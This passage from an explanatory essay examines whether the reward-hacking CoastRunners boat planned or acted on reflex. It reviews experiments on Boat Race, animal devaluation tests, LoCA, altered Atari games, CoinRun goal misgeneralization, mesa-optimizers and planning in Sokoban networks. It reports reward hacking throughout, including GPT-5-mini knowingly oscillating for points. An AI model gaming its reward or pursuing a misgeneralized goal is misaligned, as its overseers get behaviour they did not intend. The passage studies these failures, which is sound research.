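*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes actor-critic training as a "policy search method". The term is accurate if understood narrowly, because the method works on one setting of the weights at a time and looks for improvements only among random variations in how that policy plays.

Hitting a target in the CoastRunners lagoon and hitting one on the course both raise the score, and the policy-gradient formula treats the two increases in the same way. The algorithm has no representation of a loophole. It does not list the ways to score, check which of them the designers intended and choose the highest-scoring one.

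The search is also local. In the table of circle lengths, a boat that takes 45 steps per lap could score much more by taking 51, but slowing to 46 lowers its score. The boat still returns too early on the first lap, and it takes longer to complete the second, when the targets are back. Small improvements therefore lead towards tighter circles, and the boat would discover the longer lap only if its random variations sometimes produced laps of 50 steps or more.

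Larger discoveries depend on luck in the same way. The training can favour the lagoon over the course only after the boat has spent some time in both. If the boat had always gone past the lagoon's entrance early in training, the loop could not have been reinforced, however many points it offered. Running several workers at once improves the odds, because they are likely to be in different parts of the game, but it doesn't guarantee that one of them will find the best route. The loop OpenAI's boat settled into is therefore weak evidence that no other behaviour would have scored more.

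Local policy-gradient updates can also change the network's internal computation. If an early trace of look-ahead happened to raise the return, the updates would strengthen it, so the mathematics does not rule out planning.

### A controlled copy of the boat race

Researchers at DeepMind built a miniature version of the problem a year after OpenAI's post. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small board games for testing whether learning agents behave safely. One of them, Boat Race, is the five-by-five board with four arrow tiles, where an agent can collect points by stepping on and off a single arrow. The game also keeps a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures progress round the track by subtracting counter-clockwise moves from clockwise ones.

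The two ways of playing earn the same number of points per move. A lap takes eight moves, which lose eight points, and passes four arrows, which earn twelve, so it nets four points, or 0.5 per move. Stepping on and off one arrow nets one point every two moves, which is also 0.5 per move. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives a matching figure of 10 points for 20 moves of clockwise laps.

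The rewards also come in the same order. Arrows and plain squares alternate around the track, so both kinds of play produce alternating net gains of two and losses of one, starting with a gain. Their returns are therefore equal under any discount factor. In CoastRunners, by contrast, OpenAI's loop earned more than a normal race.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on the board, both with a discount of 0.99:

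- A2C is a version of A3C in which the workers stay in step with one another, so it is a close relative of the starter agent's method.
- Rainbow is an extension of DQN, so it learns by deep Q-learning and has no separate policy to adjust.

Both agents used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and no memory of earlier moves, and each trained for a million steps. Both learned to earn a high reward, but they tended, in the paper's words, to "dither instead of completing the boat race".

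Because dithering and full laps earn the same points, the reward alone cannot explain why the agents preferred dithering. A likely reason is the order in which they learn. Suppose an agent has just learned to step onto one arrow from the square before it. From the arrow, it can go back to that square, where it already knows a rewarding move, or forward to a square where it has learned nothing yet. Its expected return is higher from the familiar square, so training reinforces going back more strongly. Dithering also requires the right move on only two squares, while a full lap requires it on all eight. Leike and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it follows from how the updates work.

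Their result has some limits. They trained each agent from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, partly because A2C was sometimes unstable. The published curves average the remaining 15 runs, so they don't show whether any individual run learned to complete laps. The agents also needed much tuning before they reliably earned the visible points. Still, the exploit appeared with two quite different learning methods, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of policy gradients.

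Leike and colleagues trace the problem to the form of the reward, which is not "potential shaped". A potential-based reward gives every situation a number $\Phi(s)$, like a height on a map, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $T$ moves, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

With a potential-based shaping reward, the total depends only on where the run starts and ends, apart from the small effect of the discount. An agent that gained points by stepping onto an arrow would lose them by stepping off. Such a reward can guide an agent towards a goal but gives no net reward for circling, so designers add it to a separate reward for reaching the goal. DeepMind later gave the same diagnosis for CoastRunners. The targets rewarded the boat for moving along the course, and the game subtracted no points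 when the boat went back to hit them again.

A more recent experiment comes even closer to a pure trained reflex. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* describes a memoryless network that learns the exploit on this board from the visible points alone. The network has only two layers of 64 units, or 15,749 weights in all, and was trained using PPO with an entropy bonus of 0.01, the same as the starter agent's. The paper mentions the exploit in an appendix, without a success rate or a learning curve, so it supports the 2017 result but adds little detail.

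For the experiment's main results, the researchers trained ten networks on the hidden score, and all ten learned to circle the track properly. The researchers then gradually changed each network's weights, looking for different behaviour that kept the visible score about the same. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single arrow. Weights that produce the proper lap can therefore be close to weights that produce this exploit, and the visible score does not favour the lap.

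Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested several language models on Boat Race, showing them the board as text and listing the possible moves without explaining the points or the aim. In one game, GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two squares after move 36. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but carried on. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps instead. Over 50 moves, it averaged 24.07 visible points against 9.43 for GPT-5-mini. Neither model had any training on the game in this test, so GPT-5-mini's loop has a different origin from that of the 2017 agents, even though the moves look alike.

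Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models on the visible reward in these board games, and the results resemble the local search described above. The models could already find some way of earning points when training began, and they settled on it before trying the safer alternatives. Using larger models, changing the prompts and adjusting the entropy bonus did not solve the problem. The Boat Race evidence for the largest model, which has 14 billion weights, is more limited because the cost of training restricted the number of runs.

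## Behavioural tests that separate a habit from a plan

Policy-gradient training could have produced the looping without any planning, but that doesn't show how the trained boat selected its key presses. Animal psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Both kinds of rat behave alike as long as the food stays good, so experimenters spoil the food to tell them apart.

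### Outcome devaluation

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, two psychologists at Cambridge, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then used illness to make the experimental group dislike the food it had worked for and the control group dislike the other food. All the rats had learned to avoid a food, but only the experimental group had lost its reason to press.

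The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The experimental group pressed less than the control group. Pressing the lever had never brought the experimental rats a food they disliked, so trial and error at the lever can't explain the difference. The natural explanation is that they combined two things they had learned separately: pressing brings this food, and this food is now bad.

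The test must leave out the food. If the lever still produced it, each unpleasant mouthful could teach the rat to stop pressing, and even a pure habit would fade. But without food, it is harder to tell whether rats that keep pressing are acting from habit or never developed the aversion.

Newer experiments check for this. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats ate sucrose pellets for half an hour on each of three days. Immediately afterwards, the experimenters injected one group with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other with harmless salt water. They then tested the rats twice, first without food and then with pressing producing pellets again. If the lithium chloride group pressed less in the second test, the aversion had worked, and any persistence in the first test was a real habit. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a design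 in which every rat works for both food pellets and a sucrose solution. The experimenters spoil only one of them, so each rat serves as its own comparison.

Psychologists call a response a habit if it persists after its outcome has lost value. Rats pressing a lever for food form habits more readily when the food becomes available after varying intervals than when it depends on the number of presses. With varying intervals, pressing faster earns little extra food. The lagoon's targets are a little like food on a timer, because a boat gains nothing by circling faster than they reappear. The resemblance is only suggestive, since nobody has shown that a network trained by policy gradients shifts towards habit under the same conditions.

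### Two ways of choosing

Daw, Niv and Dayan gave an influential account of these results in 2005, using ideas from reinforcement learning. They proposed that the brain has two systems for choosing. One stores a value for each action, built up from past rewards. The other keeps a model of what leads to what, and works out the value of an action when it has to choose:

$$Q(\text{press})=\sum_o P(o\mid \text{press})\,u(o)$$

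Here $P(o \mid \text{press})$ is the probability that pressing leads to outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is what that outcome is worth to the rat now. Spoiling the food lowers $u$, so the planning system immediately gives pressing a lower value. The stored value doesn't change until the rat presses again and learns from the result. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain at the time.

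In "Habits without values", Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argue for a narrower view of habit, in which an action grows stronger in a situation because the animal has repeated it there, whatever reward it brought. On this view, a habit needn't involve stored values.

If the boat resembled OpenAI's starter agent, neither account of habit fits it exactly. It chose keys without looking up stored values, as a habit without values would, but reward, and not repetition alone, had shaped its key probabilities. The difference would hardly matter in a devaluation test, because making a target worthless changes neither a stored value nor a stored key preference until further training.

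### Why switching off the reward would be unfair

The simplest way to adapt the rat experiment to the boat would be to make the lagoon's targets worth nothing after training and see whether the boat kept circling. If it did, the circling might look like a habit.

But a planner would also keep circling unless it learned that the targets had become worthless. If the reward never reaches the boat's network, as in the starter agent, the network gets no direct signal that the points have gone. The rats found out about their food by falling ill, and a boat that plans would need a similar chance to learn about the targets.

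The on-screen score might provide that chance, since it would stop rising, but only if the digits were legible and the network had learned to read them. The network would also have to store that information. With frozen weights, it could do so only in its recurrent memory, which the starter agent clears for every new episode.

If training continued instead, even a boat acting on reflex would eventually stop circling, because training would weaken the key presses that no longer earned reward. A fair test therefore has to teach the boat that the targets no longer earn reward without retraining its choice to steer toward them.

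### Changing the reward in one place

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test for learning programs that does this. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation, and the idea comes from experiments on planning in humans and animals. The experimenters change the reward in one small part of a world and then look at whether behaviour elsewhere adjusts.

Their basic world has an exit at each end. At first, exit T1 pays 4 points and exit T2 pays 2. The test has three phases:

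1. The agent trains until its behaviour settles, and learns to head for T1 from most places.
2. The experimenters cut the reward at T1 to 1 and start the agent close to it, beyond a one-way passage. The agent can discover the new reward but can't revisit the rest of the world.
3. The agent can start anywhere again and continues to learn. At regular intervals, the experimenters place it near the middle and record whether it goes to T2.

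A small change should alter the whole route. The smallest version of this world is a grid of 25 by 4 squares, and the discount is 0.97. Suppose the agent stands 12 steps from each exit. Since $0.97^{12}\approx 0.69$, T1 is at first worth about 2.8 and T2 about 1.4. After the cut, T1 is worth about 0.7, so the agent should turn round. A planner can work this out in the middle of the grid as soon as it knows the new reward. An agent with stored values still has the old ones for the middle squares, because it has not been back there since the change.

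The score for the test adds up how long the agent keeps failing:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

At each check, $f_i$ is the fraction of runs that reach T2, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that fails every run for 1,000 steps and then succeeds every time has a regret of 1,000. On the small grid, van Seijen and colleagues obtained these averages over ten repetitions:

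| Method | What it uses to choose | Regret after the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Stored values, updated one step at a time | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ) | Stored values, with credit passed back over many steps | 14,920 |
| Learned model, weak planning | A model, but only one value update per step | 1,720 |
| Learned model, full planning | A model, with all values worked out afresh | 0 |

The full planner still had zero regret when the experimenters cut its learning rate to a tenth or added irrelevant information that made the world five times larger. Both changes considerably slowed its learning from scratch. The test therefore distinguishes planning from fast learning, which can look the same on an ordinary learning curve.

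MuZero, a more advanced planner, did less well. It is a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and searches ahead in it before each move. Van Seijen and colleagues tested an implementation of it on a version of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Even with 50 simulations per step, MuZero's best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which has no model. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa(λ), but not immediately.

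One possible reason is that parts of MuZero's predictions hold only if it keeps behaving as before. In a separate experiment on the grid, the researchers compared models that predicted different numbers of steps ahead. A one-step model had a regret of 1,680. A model that predicted five steps ahead, based on the agent's usual behaviour, had a regret of 34,770, nearly as bad as Q-learning. A boat could have the same weakness. Its network might correctly predict that a left turn leads to three targets, but only because the boat has always circled after turning left.

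In a CoastRunners version of the test, experimenters would close off the lagoon with the boat inside, make the targets worthless and continue training for a while. They would then freeze the weights, open the lagoon and start the boat on the approach to it. If the boat still turned in, that would look like a habit, since the extra training did not include the approach. If it stayed on the course, it would seem to have used what it learned in the lagoon.

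The result would be harder to interpret than on the grid, where each square has its own stored values. A neural network uses the same weights everywhere, so training in the lagoon could change how the boat steers outside it. The boat might avoid the lagoon only because it had become less inclined to approach any target. A second copy, trained in the closed lagoon for the same time with the points left on, would help measure these side effects, as the control rats did. The test could also wrongly fail a planner, because the extra training might weaken the boat's steering towards nearby targets without correcting the prediction it uses to choose a route.

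### Game-players in altered games

More often, researchers train an agent on one version of a game, stop its learning and have it play another version. This test is cruder than devaluation because it doesn't isolate the value of an outcome, but it shows how well a skill carries over to situations the agent wasn't trained on.

Months after the boat post, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, ran such a test on A3C, the method behind OpenAI's starter agent. They trained A3C on the standard version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and then changed the layout but not how the ball moved. They compared A3C with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect. To choose a move, it picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

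| Altered game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network had seen only a smaller version of ordinary Breakout, yet it did far better on all four. In another experiment, hitting bricks of six colours earned a point and hitting bricks of two colours lost one. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test the good bricks filled one half of the wall and the bad bricks the other. The Schema Network tended to aim for the good half, while A3C showed no preference for either half, even though its training had rewarded hitting some colours over others.

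These results are suggestive about the boat, but there is a serious gap in the A3C figures. Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for standard Breakout, so readers can't tell how much of the poor performance came from the changes. The training lasted only 200,000 frames, and the A3C figures average the best two of five attempts. Scores also varied widely from game to game. With the raised paddle, the picture-only agent averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 20.

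A much larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), makes the missing comparison. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues altered Atari games by changing values in the game's memory while it ran. Most changes made the games easier, or at least no harder for a person. The agents had each trained on the original game for 200 million frames, a thousand times as many as A3C had in the Breakout test. The table gives typical scores for two of them, PPO and IMPALA, which are both related to A3C. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that learns from many copies of the game at once.

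| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
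| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

The Pong result has a fairly clear explanation. In the original game, the computer opponent moves up and down with the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that trained agents use the opponent's position to decide where to put their own paddle. When the opponent stops moving, its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height, and PPO goes from winning easily to losing badly, although the ball is as visible as before. Maps of which pixels affected the agent's choice had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be simply tracking the ball.

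Kangaroo is the game most similar to the boat's case. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritise fighting enemies over rescuing the joey. Removing every danger leaves the route to the joey open, but both agents in the table scored nothing. They had learned to collect points along the way, and when those points disappeared, they did not go to the joey instead. A boat that had spent most of its training in the lagoon might likewise fail to head for the finish if the targets vanished.

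Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people, without selecting for skill at games. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in one game whose altered version added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary picture-based agents, lost more than half its score on ten of the 15.

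The human results show that the altered games were not generally harder. They don't show that people did better because they planned, since people also bring a lifetime of experience with roads, balls and colours. None of the agents in the table used a model to look ahead, so the study has no planning agent for comparison. The study is good evidence that agents of the boat's general kind depend on details of their training, but weaker evidence about what would have prevented their failures.

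### The coin that moved

The agents in those games often stopped playing competently. In another well-known experiment, the agents stayed skilled but used their skill to reach the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

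The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped well, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. In training, going right had always led to the coin. When the researchers randomised the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents did much better.

Counting coins alone would hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of cases, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50 per cent. The coin often lies on or near the route to the right, so an agent can run into it without aiming for it. If the boat hit a few relocated targets, we would need a similar comparison before concluding that it was looking for them.

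Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, using 950 images from various stages of the levels. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall at the end passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin normally lay. If the policy had been choosing moves by those estimates, the agent should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

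This is fairly direct evidence against one kind of planning, in which an agent predicts where its moves lead and picks the place the critic rates highest. It doesn't rule out planning towards some other goal, such as getting as far right as possible. A simple tendency to move right while dodging obstacles would also explain the result. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate a learned search inside the network.

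One measure of goal-directed behaviour compares how probable a path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a test on a small grid, one policy reliably went to where the goal used to be. Its path was about 8 million times more probable if it was pursuing a goal. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, the fixed rule made the path about 20 times more probable. By this standard, a boat that kept finding its way back to an empty lagoon would probably count as goal-directed. But the measure uses only the path, so it would give the same result whether the network compared routes or reacted to each picture.

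The breadth of the boat's skill would depend on what varied in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeats the CoinRun experiment, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in a new level. The boat approached its targets from many angles and after many collisions, which might have taught it to steer towards any target in sight. But the three targets in the lagoon always came back, so it could have done equally well by recognising the shoreline.

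### What a failure proves

A large drop in score after a small change shows that the agent's skill depended on something in the familiar game. It does not show that the agent was reacting without a plan, because a planner with a wrong model also fails. Suppose a Freeway player predicts where each car will be in a second and crosses when the road will be clear. If its model wrongly treats every car as moving, the player may wait in front of a parked car for the rest of the game, even though it is still comparing possible futures.

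Changing the colours is even less informative, because an agent that can't pick out its own boxer will play badly whether it plans its punches or throws them out of habit. Repainting the boat's lagoon would similarly reveal much more about the agent's vision than about whether it plans.

Passing a test can also mislead, because an agent may not need a plan to pass. IMPALA did slightly better on Freeway once the cars had stopped, but it could have done so by walking straight up the screen. An agent that has learned to approach coins can find one in a new place without comparing routes.

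The most useful tests therefore keep the scene familiar but make the usual response a poor choice, for a reason the agent has had some chance to learn. Even then, a system known to plan can look partly habitual, as MuZero's delay in Mountain Car shows. The results from altered games make it more likely that an agent like the boat acts on a trained reflex than on a plan, but they concern other agents in other games.

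### Four tests for the boat

The following predictions assume that each version of the boat has already learned to loop in the same lagoon, and that its weights stay frozen in every test except the first. "Planner" here means a version whose model covers the change made in the test, or that can learn about the change during the run.

| Change to the game | Memorised key sequence | Trained reflex | Planner |
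|---|---|---|---|
| Targets become worthless; the boat retrains only inside the closed lagoon, then starts outside | Repeats its old route unless training has altered the list | Probably still turns in, because its response on the approach has had no retraining | Stays on the course on the first attempt |
| Targets take twice as long to return | Drives the same circle and misses about half the time | Keeps circling, perhaps with wider turns while no target is in sight | Slows its laps or leaves, depending on which earns more |
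| A barrier closes the lagoon's entrance | Steers into the barrier and falls out of step | Probably pushes at the barrier or drifts; may race on if it still has good responses to the course | Turns away before touching the barrier and takes the best open route |
| A richer cluster of targets appears in view elsewhere | Ignores it | Ignores it, or heads for whichever target looks nearest or most familiar | Leaves the loop if the cluster is worth the journey |

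The invented numbers from the worked example make the second test more precise. There, a lap took 51 steps and targets returned after 50. If they took 100 steps to return, the boat would find them only on every second lap. Counting from the first hit of a good lap, the loop's discounted return would fall from 6.4 to about

$$\frac{1+0.99^{17}+0.99^{34}}{1-0.99^{102}}\approx 4.0$$

The course was worth 4.5 while its targets lasted, so a planner that noticed the longer wait for targets in the lagoon would have a reason to leave. A reflex boat would not leave for that reason, but it might leave by accident, because a lagoon without targets is unfamiliar and could throw off its steering. The experimenters would have to check whether the boat then raced sensibly or just wandered.

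The cluster allows a finer test, because the experimenters can vary its distance. Suppose that it supplies a target every 10 steps for as long as the boat stays, which makes it worth about 10.5 on arrival. Just after a hit in the lagoon, staying is worth about 5.4, since the next target is 17 steps away. The two options are equal when

$$0.99^{d}\times 10.5 = 5.4$$

which gives a distance $d$ of about 66 steps, or 13 seconds. A planner that valued points in the same way as the training algorithm should switch at about that distance. If the cluster became richer, it should be willing to travel further. A reflex boat's choice would depend more on how the targets looked on the screen. It might pass up a rich cluster for a single target that happened to be closer. A planner could have learned a different discount, so the exact distance matters less than whether it shifts with the size of the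 reward.

The barrier test is probably the easiest to carry out and the hardest to interpret. A boat that had raced a lot before it found the lagoon might still have good reflexes for the rest of the course, so it could finish the race without planning. Turning away from the barrier early would be a better sign of planning, but only if the boat had never learned to avoid similar barriers in training.

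No known account of the original boat describes any of these tests.

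## Game-playing networks that learned to plan

Nobody has reported behavioural tests on the boat, and the way OpenAI probably trained it doesn't settle whether it plans or only responds to what is on the screen. Policy-gradient training strengthens such responses, but closely related training has produced networks that plan future moves before making them. Researchers have found those moves inside the networks and changed what the networks did by altering them.

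### Learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that itself runs a search a "mesa-optimizer", or learned optimizer, and the algorithm that trains it the "base optimizer". Training produces the objective that guides the network's search, so that objective may not match the reward. A boat controlled by such a network might search for routes that score many points, or for routes with some other feature that tended to accompany points in training.

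Training can produce a learned optimizer without anyone designing one, because searching during play is sometimes the cheapest way to earn a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose that training can put a total effort $P$ into improving the network, and that the game has $N$ versions, each needing different behaviour. Giving the network the ability to do an amount $x$ of the work by its own search costs $f(x)$. Training divides what is left among the versions, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever version it meets. Each version therefore benefits from

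$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

A little more search is worth learning as long as the extra training it takes, $f'(x)$, is less than $N$. With thousands of versions, search is worth learning even if it takes a great deal of training. With one version, it is worth learning only if it takes less training than tuning the responses directly. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions and that $N$ is hard to define. For example, the boat may have had only one course, but the other racers would have been in different places on every lap.

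Training on a single course could still produce search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a program on one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn could take more space than a general procedure for solving mazes, so training that favours short programs might produce the general procedure. The lagoon requires only a few turns, repeated on every lap, which are easy to store. This makes it closer to their example of noughts and crosses, where simple rules are enough for perfect play, than to the maze.

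"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also gives reasons why search might not appear. A network has limited time to compute each action, although memory helps by storing partial results. Training also proceeds by small improvements, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve performance. The paper predicted that learned optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. But experiments on a puzzle game, published earlier that year, had already provided a possible example in a fairly small network.

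### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban without giving them a model of the game or a search routine. They used IMPALA, a relative of A3C that was also used in the altered Atari games. IMPALA's weight updates have the same basic form as A3C's, and the researchers set the entropy weight to 0.01, the same value as in OpenAI's starter agent. They report that A3C itself could also train their network effectively.

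The network, which Guez and colleagues called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), differed much more from the starter agent's. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The most successful version has three layers of memory and runs through them three times before every move, for nine layers of computation in sequence.

The researchers tested it on levels that were not in the training set and compared it with other designs:

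| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers run three times | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep image network with no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (an agent with an explicit learned model) | 21% | 84% |
| Plain LSTM, three layers run three times | 5% | 74% |

The chess network played well without explicit search, so a high score doesn't prove planning. Guez and colleagues therefore tested whether extra thinking time improved the agent's play. They blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so the network processed the same picture repeatedly. This might help a network that was still working out its moves, but not one with a fixed response to the picture. On medium-difficulty levels, the DRC's success rate rose by about 5 per cent. The result comes from five trained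 networks, each tested on the same 5,000 levels.

A simpler LSTM network, used as a control, showed no such improvement. It is the network most similar to the starter agent, because it has 200 memory units with no built-in link to places on the board, and the starter agent has 256. Its lack of improvement hints that such a memory is less suited to planning, but a network that finished planning at the first look would also gain nothing from waiting.

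The DRC might also have improved just because its memory starts blank and needs a few steps to settle before the network's responses work properly. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and their experiments don't show what the network computed during those steps.

### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines the internal workings of a DRC network trained for 250 million steps. The paper counts a network as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

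To look for plans, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later arrive there and from which direction. Each probe for a single square had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on the picture of the board. The probes trained on the network's activity did far better, which means the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

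The control would be especially important for the boat, because on a regular loop the boat's present position is usually enough to predict its next target. A probe that found the next target in the network's memory would be very weak evidence of planning unless it did better than a probe given only the screen.

The researchers also changed the network's plans. They built two sets of 200 levels, one for changing the player's route and one for a box's. Every level had a short and a long route to the solution, and the network normally took the short one. During play, they added the activity pattern for "never goes here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the first step of the long route to the appropriate square. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

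| Layer changed | Player's route: real pattern | Player's route: random | Box's route: real pattern | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results. The real patterns had a modest advantage over them for boxes in the first layer and a large advantage for both kinds of route in the third layer. Changing the plans changed what the agent did for the rest of the level, so the plans were not just a by-product of the network's activity.

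Extra time also improved the plans. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately with each pass through the network. This weakens the warm-up explanation, although a plan forming in a blank memory is in a sense a memory warming up. The researchers also give examples in which the network first marked out a shorter route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

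### One plan or several?

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another DRC on harder levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they altered the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the change in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Altering the planned direction of the player had much less effect.

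This network also sometimes walked the player in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduced its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of them starting in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles and raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. When the researchers retrained the network with a waiting move that carried a smaller penalty than walking, it waited more, but the total time it spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same. They conclude that most of the circling gave the network time to improve its plan.

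Circling can therefore accompany planning, even when it looks pointless. The boat's circles have a simpler explanation, though, because they earned points directly.

Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that their network was searching in the full sense. They found no sign that it held several plans at once, gave each a value and picked the best, but they had low confidence that it didn't. If they were right, the network improved a single plan until it was good enough to follow.

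A later study of the same network goes a long way towards answering this doubt. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found parts of the memory that work like maps of the board. In one map, high activity on a square means that a box on that square will move right. Others stand for the remaining directions. The network builds a plan from them roughly as follows:

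1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. Its weights extend these marks a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the paths meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it if it leads nowhere.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

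The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good paths. At first both were active, but soon only one remained active. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. They also erased what the 59 path maps had stored from earlier steps, and the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other maps reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

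Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a real mesa-optimizer. The evidence for competing plans is strong, but the network evaluates them in an unusual way. The activity of a path doesn't fall as the path gets longer, even though every extra step reduces the score. Shorter paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The network represents several possible futures, and its move depends on which one wins, so "a trained reflex" would describe it poorly. Some readers may still not accept this competition between growing paths as a search guided by an explicit objective, which the original definition of a mesa-optimizer requires.

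*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks that carry memory from one move to the next with networks that don't, using roughly equal computation. The networks with memory did better in every setting. This would be expected if plans take several moves to develop, but the comparison measures performance and doesn't look for plans. The starter agent had a memory of this general kind, so the network steering the boat probably did too.

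### Must a capable agent contain a model?

The Sokoban networks show that planning can emerge, but not that it has to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about the predictions that planning relies on. In the paper, a world model gives the probability of each possible next situation, for any current situation and action.

Their theorem is about an agent that receives a goal as well as a view of its situation. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching one place and then another, and it can offer alternatives. The theorem assumes that:

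- the world has a finite number of situations and at least two actions, and its rules stay the same;
- the agent sees the whole situation and could eventually get from any situation to any other;
- the agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal;
- for every goal of up to $n$ stages, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of the world. If the true probability of some result is $p$, the error in the reconstructed value is at most

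$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

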